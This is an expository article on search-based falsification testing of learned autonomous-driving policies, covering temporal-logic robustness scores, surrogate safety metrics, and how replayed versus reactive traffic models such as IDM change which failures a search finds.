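# Search-based testing of learned driving policies against reactive simulated road users

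## The driving policy, the simulator and the search problem

Search-based testing is a way to find faults in automated driving systems before they reach the road. A tester states a safety requirement ("the car never hits another vehicle"), sets up a simulated road with other traffic, and runs an algorithm that varies the traffic until the simulated car breaks the requirement. The simulated car is called the ego vehicle, and the software that drives it is the driving policy, a function from what the car observes to its next trajectory or control command. Engineers once wrote these functions by hand, but many now train neural networks instead, which have no list of rules that a reviewer could check for mistakes.

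A cut-in is a typical case. The ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when a car from the next lane, travelling at 20 metres per second, moves in 20 metres ahead of it. If neither car changes speed, the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second and they collide after four seconds. Almost any policy will brake in time, so the tester wants to know whether a smaller gap, or a different pattern of braking by the other driver, would cause a collision.

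### Why road miles are not enough

The alternative is to drive real cars and count crashes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how many miles that would take. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, a fleet must drive n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) miles without a death to demonstrate with confidence C that its probability is at least R. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death, or about twelve and a half years for 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, takes about 8.8 billion miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for human drivers at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, so matching it would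 still take more than 200 million miles without a death.

Waymo, the robotaxi operator, has now reached that scale, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is plenty for measuring common outcomes. By the company's own count, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a separate study that found a 68% lower crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result.

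The 275 million miles also assumes no deaths during the test. By the RAND report's formula, a single death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Waymo's total also combines miles driven by many software releases. A retrained policy is a different function from the one that drove last year's miles, and no developer can drive hundreds of millions of miles to test each release before shipping it.

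### Kinds of driving policy

In a rule-based policy, engineers write the decision logic, such as braking if the time to contact drops below some threshold or changing lane only if the gap behind exceeds some length. Such a policy is usually part of a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Engineers can often work out on paper where a rule fails, but the interactions between modules are harder to reason about. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a perception module may do well on detection metrics that have little to do with good planning.

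A learned policy is fitted to data or trained by reward. Imitation learning fits a network to data by adjusting it until its output matches what human or expert drivers did. PilotNet (2016) learned steering from camera images this way and drove a real car. Expert drivers rarely get into trouble, so the data contain few examples of recovering from it. A policy that drifts slightly off the expert's path reaches situations it has seldom trained on, errs a little more there, and drifts further. Developers have tried to reduce this known weakness by adding artificial perturbations to the training data, as in ChauffeurNet, or by training the policy on the actions of a simulated teacher that has access to the true state of the scene. But such a teacher may react to a pedestrian the student policy's cameras cannot detect, and the student then learns from an action whose cause is missing from its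 input.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, with a numerical reward for progress and penalties for collisions. The policy learns from the consequences of its own mistakes, and Guan and colleagues see this as the method's main use, as a supplement to imitation. The policy may also drive in ways no human would. Testers have the further concern that a policy trained among simulated drivers who always give way may depend on that behaviour.

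"End-to-end" describes how much of the path from sensors to driving action developers optimise together, whether the policy learns by imitation, by reward or by both. Early end-to-end policies mapped camera images directly to steering commands. Current ones such as UniAD still contain recognisable stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but developers train these stages together to improve the final plan. When such a system fails, it can be hard to tell which part was responsible. Joint training also permits shortcuts, such as relying on the car's current speed and neglecting the camera image.

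### Simulators, open loop and closed loop

An object-level simulator keeps a list of road users with their positions, speeds and sizes, and passes that list to the policy. A sensor-level simulator also renders what the cameras and lidar (laser ranging) would pick up, and the policy must detect other road users from that data. CARLA, a simulator common in research, supports both: the TransFuser policy takes camera and lidar data from it, while PlanT takes objects. Object-level runs need far less computation, which matters when a search may require thousands of them. But they skip perception, so they cannot reveal failures such as overlooking a white van against a bright sky, and they cannot test a policy that accepts only images.

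Open-loop evaluation requires no running simulation. The tester feeds the policy recorded observations and reports the average distance between the trajectory it proposes and the one the human driver took. The policy's output never affects what it observes next, whereas in closed-loop simulation, if the ego vehicle brakes late, the next observation shows the car ahead closer.

Older open-loop metrics are weak predictors of closed-loop driving, but newer ones do better. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes an experiment by Codevilla and colleagues with 45 models, in which even the best open-loop metrics only loosely predicted closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a plan against recorded traffic, with closed-loop results from Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA. The product of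 three NAVSIM scores (avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and making progress) ranked methods almost as the closed-loop benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across only eight methods. However, a tester needs to find the particular run in which one policy fails, and a ranking of methods doesn't identify it. The same paper suggests that small open-loop deviations grow into closed-loop failures, and an average distance to a recorded path won't expose such a run.

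A closed-loop simulator also needs a way to move the road users around the ego vehicle. The simplest is log replay, which moves them along their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. The alternative is to make them reactive, so that the simulator recomputes their motion from the current scene, including the ego vehicle. The rule or trained network that moves reactive road users is called the traffic model. *iPad* (2025), a paper on an end-to-end policy, provides some evidence that the choice matters. It compared 20 saved training checkpoints and found that those with better collision scores against replayed traffic tended to drive worse in closed loop. The paper attributes this to the fact that real drivers react and replayed ones do not, but it did not test that explanation, and checkpoints of a single model are a narrow sample.

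### The search problem

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the problem compactly. There is a system under test (here the driving policy), an environment (the road, the vehicle dynamics, the other traffic) and a requirement ψ. The search may set disturbances: a starting gap, another driver's acceleration, noise on a sensor. A sequence of disturbances x = [x₁, …, x_T] produces a run s = [s₁, …, s_T], the states of the whole scene over time. With system and environment held fixed, the disturbances are the only thing left to vary, and the simulator becomes a function

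s = f(x).

A single run must be enough to show that the requirement has been violated. "The ego vehicle never collides" meets this condition because one collision violates it. "The ego vehicle eventually reaches its destination" does not, because the vehicle might still arrive later, however long the run. Adding a deadline of 100 seconds fixes this, since a run can then show that the vehicle missed the deadline.

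A tester can then set one of three tasks. Falsification is the search for any x with f(x) ∉ ψ, that is, any run that violates the requirement; such a run is a counterexample. Most-likely failure analysis needs in addition a probability density p(x) for how often each disturbance sequence occurs in real traffic, and looks for the x that maximises p(x) among all those that lead to failure. Failure probability estimation computes

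P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}],

the share of runs that would fail if x came at random from p.

The tasks differ in how much they depend on p. A falsifier needs no model of how people drive, so it may return an implausible failure, such as one in which a car cuts in and then stops on an empty motorway. The most likely failure is more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix, but it is only as credible as p. A regulator would like to have the probability of failure, but this estimate is the most sensitive to errors in p, because a mature system tends to fail under rare disturbances, where data on human driving are scarcest.

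All three are hard because there are so many possible sequences of actions. Suppose the other driver in the cut-in can choose among five accelerations every half second for eight seconds. That makes sixteen choices and 5¹⁶ sequences, about 150 billion, for one car and one starting gap. Random sampling will seldom find a rare failure in a space of that size. Most methods therefore guide the search with a score that falls as a run gets closer to violating the requirement, such as the smallest distance between the two cars or a more general measure called robustness.

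### The black-box assumption

The search needs only to submit disturbances and get a run back, and nothing in s = f(x) refers to the inside of the policy. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly.

The alternative to black-box testing is formal verification, which builds a mathematical model of the system and either finds a violation or proves that none exists. This works for small neural networks by analysing their weights. Networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it, and verifying a camera-driven policy would also require a mathematical model of the camera images. Most learned policies therefore have to be tested as black boxes. Testers sometimes prefer this anyway, because an outside body can test a policy without the manufacturer revealing how it works, and the same search code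 can run on a retrained network.

The drawback is that the search can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. If a million runs turn up no failures, confidence in the policy grows, but it is hard to say by how much. The Stanford AI Lab lists this as an open problem in its overview of these methods.

Black-box algorithms also differ in how much control over the simulator they need. Some only need to run simulations from start to finish, while others must stop the simulator at a given state, apply one disturbance and continue, a step that Corso and colleagues write as s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t). Many of the latter can't be used if the simulator cannot save and restore its state, or if its owner will not expose that state.

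### Where the method comes from

The formulation predates learned driving. It comes from research on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches of mode, as a car's engine and automatic gearbox do. Around 2009 and 2010, Fainekos and Pappas, and separately Donzé and Maler, developed ways to evaluate formulas in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about events over time) to a numerical margin instead of just true or false. A search can then look for a violation by trying to push the margin below zero. Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2010) did this with random sampling in *Monte-carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*. Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *S-TaLiRo*, released a toolbox that applied the idea to models in Simulink, a graphical modelling environment widely used in industry. Breach,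 another toolbox from the same period, was still in use years later, and *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) builds on its code.

Early automotive work tested engines rather than driving. *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems* (2015) ran S-TaLiRo on an industrial-size engine model. The limits of search were also apparent early. *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* notes that most techniques often do poorly when the cost function has many local minima or sudden jumps. Traffic produces both, since one car merges either ahead of another or behind it.

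The other source of these methods is aviation. A collision avoidance system advises pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft converge, and one common criterion for failure is that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Ritchie Lee and colleagues searched for such encounters in 2015, using a method they called adaptive stress testing. They treated the simulator as a black box, with no access to its state and no control over it except through the seed of its random number generator. The Stanford AI Lab's overview describes how Mark Koren and colleagues applied stress testing to autonomous vehicles in 2018, and how Markus Koschi and colleagues found failures in 2019 of an adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance function that holds a set distance to the car ahead. In those failures, the lead vehicle sped up and slowed down in intricate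 patterns that ordinary sampling would rarely have produced.

### What changes when the traffic responds

In the cruise-control tests, the search fixed the lead vehicle's motion in advance, whereas reactive road users respond to the ego vehicle. At each step, the ego vehicle's policy π chooses an action a_t = π(o_t) based on its observation o_t of the scene s_t. The traffic model τ sets the other road users' actions b_t = τ(s_t, x_t), and the physics g determines the next scene s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, b_t). Under log replay, b_t depends only on the time step, whereas under a reactive model it depends on s_t, which reflects the ego vehicle's earlier actions, so the policy influences the traffic it is tested against.

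In the cut-in, suppose one policy brakes at 2 metres per second squared as soon as the other car appears, while a second holds its speed for two seconds. After those two seconds, the first is 14 metres behind the other car and closing at 1 metre per second, while the second is 10 metres behind and closing at 5. If a script now makes the other car brake, the two policies face very different problems, although the script is identical. If the other car is reactive, it may not brake at all. A traffic model that responds to the car behind might make the other car speed up when the ego vehicle gets too close, and the second policy's mistake would then not cause a collision. Replay can also produce a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. If the ego vehicle brakes harder than the recorded driver did, a replayed car behind may drive into it.

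With reactive traffic, a disturbance changes how the other car responds instead of fixing its path. For example, it might subtract 1 metre per second squared from whatever acceleration the traffic model would have chosen. The resulting path depends on both drivers. The function f still exists, provided the tester holds the policy, the traffic model and any random seeds fixed, but it now includes the whole feedback loop, and a small disturbance early in the run can determine whether the other car merges at all.

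Reactive traffic also makes counterexamples harder to reuse after retraining. Replaying the same x with the retrained policy usually produces a different run, because the surrounding cars react to the new policy's behaviour. If the collision no longer occurs, the retraining may have fixed the fault, or the traffic may no longer trigger it. Distinguishing between these requires a new search against the retrained policy.

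## Writing a safety requirement as a number

A search needs a way to tell which of two safe runs came closer to failure. A pass-or-fail verdict cannot show this, because an ego vehicle that stops 10 metres short of the car ahead and one that stops 10 centimetres short both pass. Waga (2020) notes in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* that a simulator for self-driving cars typically runs at about the speed of real time, so a single run takes at least several seconds. Because testers can make only a few runs, they need a score that guides the search well, and they can derive one from the requirement itself.

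### Signal temporal logic

Many testers first write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating how numerical quantities must behave over time. Corso and colleagues prefer such a language to plain English because it is less ambiguous and because a computer can efficiently evaluate the requirement on a recorded run.

The smallest STL formula compares a signal, such as speed, with a threshold. The operators "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" build larger formulas from smaller ones, and three more operators refer to time. "Always" means that a formula holds at every moment of an interval, and "eventually" means that it holds for at least one moment. "Until" means that one formula holds up to the moment another becomes true. A subscript gives the interval in seconds, so always[0,8] covers the next eight seconds.

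Let d be the gap in metres between the ego vehicle and the car ahead. A no-collision requirement is then

always[0,8] (d > 0).

A braking requirement also needs the closing speed c and the ego vehicle's deceleration b:

always[0,8] (if d < 20 and c > 2, then eventually[0,1.5] (b > 3)).

In words, whenever the ego vehicle is within 20 metres of the car ahead and closing at more than 2 metres per second, it must brake at more than 3 metres per second squared at some point in the next 1.5 seconds. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) say in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* that most requirements in industry have this form, a trigger followed by a countermeasure.

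"Until" suits rules such as "stay behind the stop line until the light is green". But the second condition must come true within the interval, so if the light stays red throughout, the run violates the formula even though the car never moved.

### The rules for robustness

A computer works out the robustness of a formula, written ρ, from the inside outwards, using one rule for each operator.

| Formula, evaluated at time t | Robustness |
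|---|---|
| signal v > threshold k | v(t) − k |
| signal v < threshold k | k − v(t) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂ | the maximum, for t′ from t+a to t+b, of the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t up to t′ |

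"And" takes the minimum of its two parts' values because both parts must hold. "Always" is an "and" over every moment in the interval, so it also takes the minimum, while "eventually" is an "or" over those moments and takes the maximum. "If φ₁ then φ₂" needs no separate rule because it means "not φ₁, or φ₂".

A positive value means the run satisfies the requirement, a negative value means the run violates it, and zero leaves the verdict open. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines the true margin as how far one could perturb the signal before the verdict changed, and the size of the computed value never exceeds that margin. If ρ is 4 metres for the no-collision requirement, the recorded gap could be wrong by anything under 4 metres at every moment and the run would still pass. This guarantee covers only the recorded signal.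 A much smaller change in a disturbance, such as 10 centimetres in the starting gap, may alter the whole run, particularly when other drivers react to it.

### The cut-in, worked through

From here on, the cut-in uses fixed values, and the car cutting in is slightly slower than before. The ego vehicle drives at 25 metres per second. The other car enters the ego vehicle's lane g metres ahead at 18 metres per second and holds its speed. The policy does nothing for 1 second, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The starting gap g is the only disturbance.

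The ego vehicle is 7 metres per second faster than the car ahead. During the first second the gap therefore shrinks by 7 metres. Once braking starts, the closing speed falls by 6 metres per second every second and reaches zero after 7/6 = 1.17 seconds. In that time the gap shrinks by a further

7² / (2 × 6) = 4.1 metres.

The gap is smallest 2.17 seconds after the cut-in, when the two speeds match, and by then it has shrunk by 7 + 4.1 = 11.1 metres. "Always" takes the minimum over the run, so

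ρ = g − 11.1.

A starting gap g of 20 metres gives a robustness ρ of 8.9, and a gap of 10 metres gives −1.1, a collision. A simple search is enough here, because each metre taken off g lowers ρ by 1 until it turns negative. The negative values assume that the simulator keeps computing the gap after contact, as if the cars could pass through each other. If it stops the run at contact, every collision scores about zero.

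### Other measures of danger

Robustness is one of many quantities a search can minimise. Traffic researchers have long used surrogate safety measures, which stand in for crashes because crashes are too rare to study directly. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) traces the approach to General Motors, which popularised the study of near-collisions in 1968. The paper warns that many of these measures were designed to analyse human drivers, and that testers of automated vehicles should choose and adapt them with care.

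The simplest measure is the minimum distance between two road users. In the cut-in scenario, it equals the robustness of the no-collision requirement as long as the cars do not touch. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the time left before impact if neither car changes speed. Impact speed measures how severe a collision is. The following values come from the cut-in scenario, with the other car holding a constant speed.

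| Starting gap (m) | Robustness (m) | Smallest time to collision (s) | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | 1.9 | no impact |
| 15 | 3.9 | 1.1 | no impact |
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.6 | no impact |
| 10 | −1.1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 5 | −6.1 | 0 | 7.0 |

Time to collision works well when one car follows another but often fails at intersections. In their review, Westhofen and colleagues explain that the usual version treats each vehicle as a moving point and predicts a collision only if both points reach the same place at the same instant. Two cars on crossing paths rarely meet that condition, even when they are about to pass within a metre of each other, so the measure is infinite in many intersection scenes. Giving the vehicles a size, or predicting several possible paths for each, helps somewhat. Westhofen and colleagues recommend using several measures together for urban intersections.

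Impact speed, by contrast, ranks collisions but is zero for every safe run, so it cannot lead a search to its first collision. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 19 formalised driving rules, uses a related quantity only to rank collisions. Its pass-or-fail rule for cars is that the outlines of two vehicles never overlap. If they do, the score is the kinetic energy that both vehicles lose.

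Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye, supplies a threshold for the gap. It gives the distance a following car needs in order to stop in time if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

d_min = v_r·T + ½·a·T² + (v_r + a·T)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and T is the rear car's response time. The rear car's acceleration during that time is at most a, and it then brakes at b_r or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_f. In the cut-in, T is 1 second, a is zero and b_r is 6 m/s². If b_f is also 6 m/s², the safe distance is 25 + 52.1 − 27 = 50.1 metres.

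A cut-in at 20 metres, which the policy survives with 8.9 metres to spare, begins 30 metres short of the RSS distance. Robustness measures what happened in one run, in which the other driver kept going, whereas the RSS distance is based on the worst that driver could do. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique*, point out that assuming the worst removes the need to estimate anyone's intentions.

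Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022), in *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification*, built a search objective partly on RSS. They simulated a pedestrian crossing in front of a car that used CARLA's emergency braking system, and counted the time steps in which the pedestrian was closer than the RSS distance. They added terms for plain distance and for a collision. Runs with more of these risky steps were more likely to end in a collision, as a search objective requires, but the test covered only one kind of crossing and one braking system. The same count could mislead on a motorway, where an ego vehicle steadily following another at slightly less than the RSS distance would be counted as risky at every time step even if nothing happened.

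### Several requirements at once

A policy can avoid hitting anything by never moving, so testers usually need more than one requirement. Benchmarks often combine them in a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in comfort can offset a small loss in safety.

One alternative is to leave the numbers separate. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines a search problem with a list of fitness functions and a separate function, the oracle, that decides from their values whether the test failed. Fitness functions compute the numbers that guide an evolutionary search, which creates new tests from the best earlier ones. A tester can then change what guides the search without changing what counts as a failure.

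Chang and colleagues rank their rules instead. A rule's weight is 2 raised to the number of rules ranked below it, and a run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. In their four-rule example the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a collision (8) outweighs all the other violations together (6). They checked the ranking against a public dataset in which people chose between pairs of driving trajectories. The ranking agreed with the majority choice in 80.9% of pairs, close to the typical annotator's rate of about 84%.

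The exact wording of a requirement affected the results, though not always by much. Scoring a run by the sum of its clearance violations instead of the worst one changed the preferred trajectory in 6 pairs. Checking whether only the car's centre, instead of its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road changed it in 69 pairs.

They then ran a search against two drivers in the MetaDrive simulator: a rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians, 96.9% of the learned policy's runs were counterexamples. A run counted as a counterexample if it broke any rule, and the rules include staying near the centre of the lane and limiting jerk. The average error value was only 0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that most of the violations were minor. With a long enough list of rules, nearly every run breaks at least one, so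 the share of failing runs is a poor measure of safety.

A list of broken rules is more informative than a measure based only on collisions. In one scenario, the ego vehicle drove straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turned left across its path. With some settings, the ego vehicle failed to yield and hit the other car. With others, it avoided the collision by swerving off the road, which a collision-only measure would have counted as a success.

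### Flat regions

An objective function is flat where changing the disturbance does not change its value, and a search can do no better than guess in those regions. In the cut-in, impact speed is flat for both large and small starting gaps. It is zero for every gap above 11.1 metres, and it is 7 metres per second for every gap below 7 metres because the cars then collide before the policy brakes.

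Formulas that look sensible can also have flat regions. Chang and colleagues scored a car that leaves the road by how much of the car's area was off the road. Once the whole car is off the road, that area stops growing, so a car 1 metre into a field scores the same as one 50 metres in. They added the square of the distance to the road, which keeps growing as the car moves farther away. They did not include this change in their comparison of alternative formulas, so it is unknown how much it helps a search.

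A related difficulty is that robustness, as a minimum, depends on a single moment. If a disturbance makes the ego vehicle brake later in five places but leaves its closest approach unchanged, ρ does not change. When the closest approach switches from one moment to another, the slope of ρ can change abruptly. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) attributes most falsifiers' use of derivative-free optimisers to these nested minima and maxima and to the complexity of the simulated systems. Corso and colleagues list smooth approximations to robustness as another remedy. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) extends the specification language with versions of "eventually" and "until" that average over time.

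### Units that swamp each other

Suppose the tester adds a comfort limit to the cut-in, so that the requirement becomes always (d > 0 and b < 8). The policy never brakes harder than 6, so the comfort half has a constant margin of 2. "And" takes the smaller margin:

ρ = min(g − 11.1, 2).

The value of ρ is 2 for every starting gap above 13.1 metres, so the search cannot use it to distinguish a gap of 14 metres from one of 40. Measuring the gap in centimetres makes this far worse, because the gap's margin becomes a hundred times larger and ρ stays at 2 until the cars are within 2 centimetres of touching. The braking requirement is vulnerable to the same problem because it compares metres, metres per second and metres per second squared.

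Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem and measured its effect on the falsification toolbox Breach. One of their requirements for a model of an automatic transmission was that vehicle speed stay below a limit and engine speed stay below 4,780 revolutions per minute. They multiplied the vehicle speed signal and its limit by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which only changes the unit. For two versions of the requirement, Breach went from finding a violation in all 30 trials to finding none.

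The obvious remedy is to put the signals on a common scale. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) does this by using a fixed range for each signal to convert robustness to a value between 0 and 1. The tester must know those ranges in advance, and the conversion can change which of two runs counts as closer to failure, because it compares margins as proportions of each range instead of as absolute values.

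Rescaling can also make the search less effective. Multiplying speed by 10 gave the two transmission signals a similar size, but Breach's average over five versions of the requirement fell from 11.2 successes in 30 to 0.4. The engine in that model could not exceed 4,780 rpm, so its margin could never turn negative. After rescaling, that margin was usually the smaller of the two, and Breach spent its runs minimizing it.

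Zhang and colleagues' own remedy avoids comparing the two margins. Breaking either half of an "and" breaks the whole requirement, so their algorithm picks one half at each step and tries to falsify it alone. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, mostly picking the half that has given the highest reward and sometimes trying the other. The reward is the fraction by which that half's robustness has fallen so far, so it has no units. For an "or", where both halves must fail at the same moment, the algorithm scores one half only at the times when the other is already false.

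On the five rescaled transmission requirements, this method raised the average from 0.4 successes to 27.6. In the two cases where Breach had dropped from 30 successes to none, the method succeeded in 26 to 30 trials whatever the unit. It did not solve the problem of requirements that are inherently hard to break. On the hardest fuel-control requirement, it never succeeded in more than 7 of 30 trials. The method handles only two sub-formulas at a time, and the experiments involved a transmission, a fuel controller and a magnet, but no traffic.

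### Near misses of no interest

A search minimises whatever number it is given, including in ways the tester did not foresee. If that number is minimum distance and the search can also set the speeds, it may return a traffic jam in which cars creep along safely 1 metre apart. The cut-in with a starting gap of 15 metres is far more dangerous, but its gap never falls below 3.9 metres, so it scores worse as a test. Time to collision ranks the two correctly because it accounts for closing speed.

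Sometimes the ego vehicle does come close to another road user, but for reasons that have little to do with its policy. In one scenario that Chang and colleagues examined, several pedestrians walked up close to the ego vehicle. Trajectories that swerved to keep clear of the pedestrians ranked higher by default, but most of the human judges preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had approached it. Placing predictability above clearance fixed the ranking for that scenario. A more general solution would have to establish who was at fault.

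*Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner, 2021) requires a good test to have the correct form and to challenge the system. A "left turn at intersection" test in which the two cars arrive half a minute apart does neither. Reactive traffic makes the correct form harder to guarantee. In the cut-in, a scripted car always enters the lane, but a reactive one may notice the ego vehicle and stay in its own lane, leaving no car ahead to measure a gap to. If the simulator reports a large default value for all such runs, the cost function is flat across every disturbance that keeps the other driver from cutting in.

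The search can instead minimise an objective with two stages. While the other car is outside the lane, the objective is a large constant plus that car's sideways distance from the lane, which guides the search towards runs with a cut-in. Once the car is in the lane, the objective is the robustness of the no-collision requirement. The constant must be large enough that any run with a cut-in scores lower than any run without one.

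## Choosing how the other road users respond

In the cut-in, the policy collides at any starting gap below 11.1 metres, but only if the other car holds its speed after merging. Real drivers often change speed. They may accelerate to make room if they notice a fast car close behind, or brake if they meet a queue. Each response changes the smallest safe gap, so before starting a search, the tester has to decide how other road users will behave.

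### One policy, three drivers

Suppose the other driver yields, accelerating at 1 metre per second squared from half a second after the merge. In that first half-second the closing speed is still 7 metres per second, and the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres. Over the next half-second the closing speed falls to 6.5 and the gap shrinks by another 3.4 metres. Then the policy brakes at 6 while the other car keeps accelerating at 1, so the closing speed falls by 7 metres per second every second. The gap shrinks by a last

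6.5² / (2 × 7) = 3.0 metres,

which makes 9.9 metres in all.

Now suppose the other driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared from the same moment. The ego vehicle stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest at the end and only the stopping distances matter. The ego vehicle covers 25 metres before it brakes and 25² / (2 × 6) = 52.1 metres while braking, a total of 77.1. The other car covers 9 metres in its first half-second and 18² / (2 × 4) = 40.5 metres while braking, a total of 49.5. The policy therefore needs a starting gap of 77.1 − 49.5 = 27.6 metres.

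| Starting gap (m) | ρ if the other car accelerates | ρ if it holds its speed | ρ if it brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −17.1 |
| 15 | 5.1 | 3.9 | −12.6 |
| 20 | 10.1 | 8.9 | −7.6 |
| 30 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 2.4 |

The policy is the same in every column, but with a 20-metre gap it passes comfortably against two of the drivers and hits the third at 5.6 metres per second. Let F(π, τ) be the set of starting gaps at which policy π collides in traffic model τ. Depending on τ, this set contains every gap below 9.9, 11.1 or 27.6 metres. A search can only find failures in F(π, τ), so the failures it finds depend on both the policy and the traffic model.

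### Log replay

Log replay needs almost no computation because each step only looks up the vehicles' recorded positions. Every movement is one a person made, but in response to the recorded ego vehicle rather than the one under test.

Replay can make a test too harsh once the ego vehicle departs from the recording. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) points out that replayed drivers seem far more aggressive than real ones because they stay on their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested this by making the ego vehicle drive differently from the recording. Replay produced many collisions and near-collisions, and every learned traffic model in the comparison produced substantially fewer.

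Replayed traffic can also be too easy. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, note that a policy can wait for a merging gap that is certain to open because it did in the recording. For this reason they train their model among reactive cars, but they evaluate it against replayed ones because reactive traffic would mix the traffic model's errors with the ego vehicle's. This is reasonable for comparing average performance, but it suits a search less well because a search favours unusual situations, where the ego vehicle has probably left the recorded path and the replayed drivers are least believable.

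### The Intelligent Driver Model

The usual rule for making traffic reactive is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. A car with speed v, gap s to the car ahead and closing speed Δv accelerates at

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²],

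where the desired gap is

s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b)).

On an open road, the car accelerates towards its desired speed v₀ at a rate of at most a. The exponent δ, which Treiber and colleagues set to 4, controls how the acceleration decreases as the car nears v₀. The term (s*/s)² slows the car and grows quickly once the actual gap s is smaller than the desired gap s*. The desired gap consists of a standing distance s₀, a time headway T and an allowance for closing speed that depends on the comfortable braking rate b.

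At each step, the simulator finds the car directly ahead of the IDM car in the same lane, computes the IDM car's acceleration, and moves the IDM car a little further along its lane. The rule has no input for cars behind or in the next lane. Treiber and colleagues deliberately left out lane changes, which had little effect on the jams they were studying but matter a great deal in a cut-in.

After the merge, the ego vehicle is behind the other car and so has no influence on it. With a = 1 m/s², v₀ = 30 m/s and an open road, the IDM car starts to accelerate at 1 − (18/30)⁴ = 0.87 m/s² whether or not the ego vehicle brakes. The collision threshold drops to about 9.3 metres, lower even than with the yielding driver, which makes this a lenient test. Although the IDM car is nominally reactive, here it behaves like a scripted one. IDM also doesn't model lane changes, so the cut-in itself requires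 a script or a separate rule such as MOBIL.

With the roles swapped, the ego vehicle changes lane at 18 metres per second, 20 metres in front of an IDM car doing 25. The IDM car does not react while the ego vehicle is moving across. Once the ego vehicle is in the lane, with s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s and b = 2 m/s², the desired gap is 101 metres and the formula gives a deceleration of 25 m/s², which is more than any ordinary road car can achieve. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern, in which IDM cars ignore an attempted lane change and then brake too sharply when it happens anyway. Because Treiber and colleagues designed the model to be free of collisions, a policy can merge recklessly in front of such a car without causing a crash.

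### Learned traffic models

A learned traffic model replaces the formula with a network fitted to recorded traffic. One family of these models borrows its design from language models. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cuts recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and clusters them into a fixed vocabulary of short movements, called motion tokens. It then predicts each road user's next token from that road user's past movements, the nearby road, and all neighbours within 50 metres. A car behind or alongside can therefore change the prediction, which is impossible under IDM.

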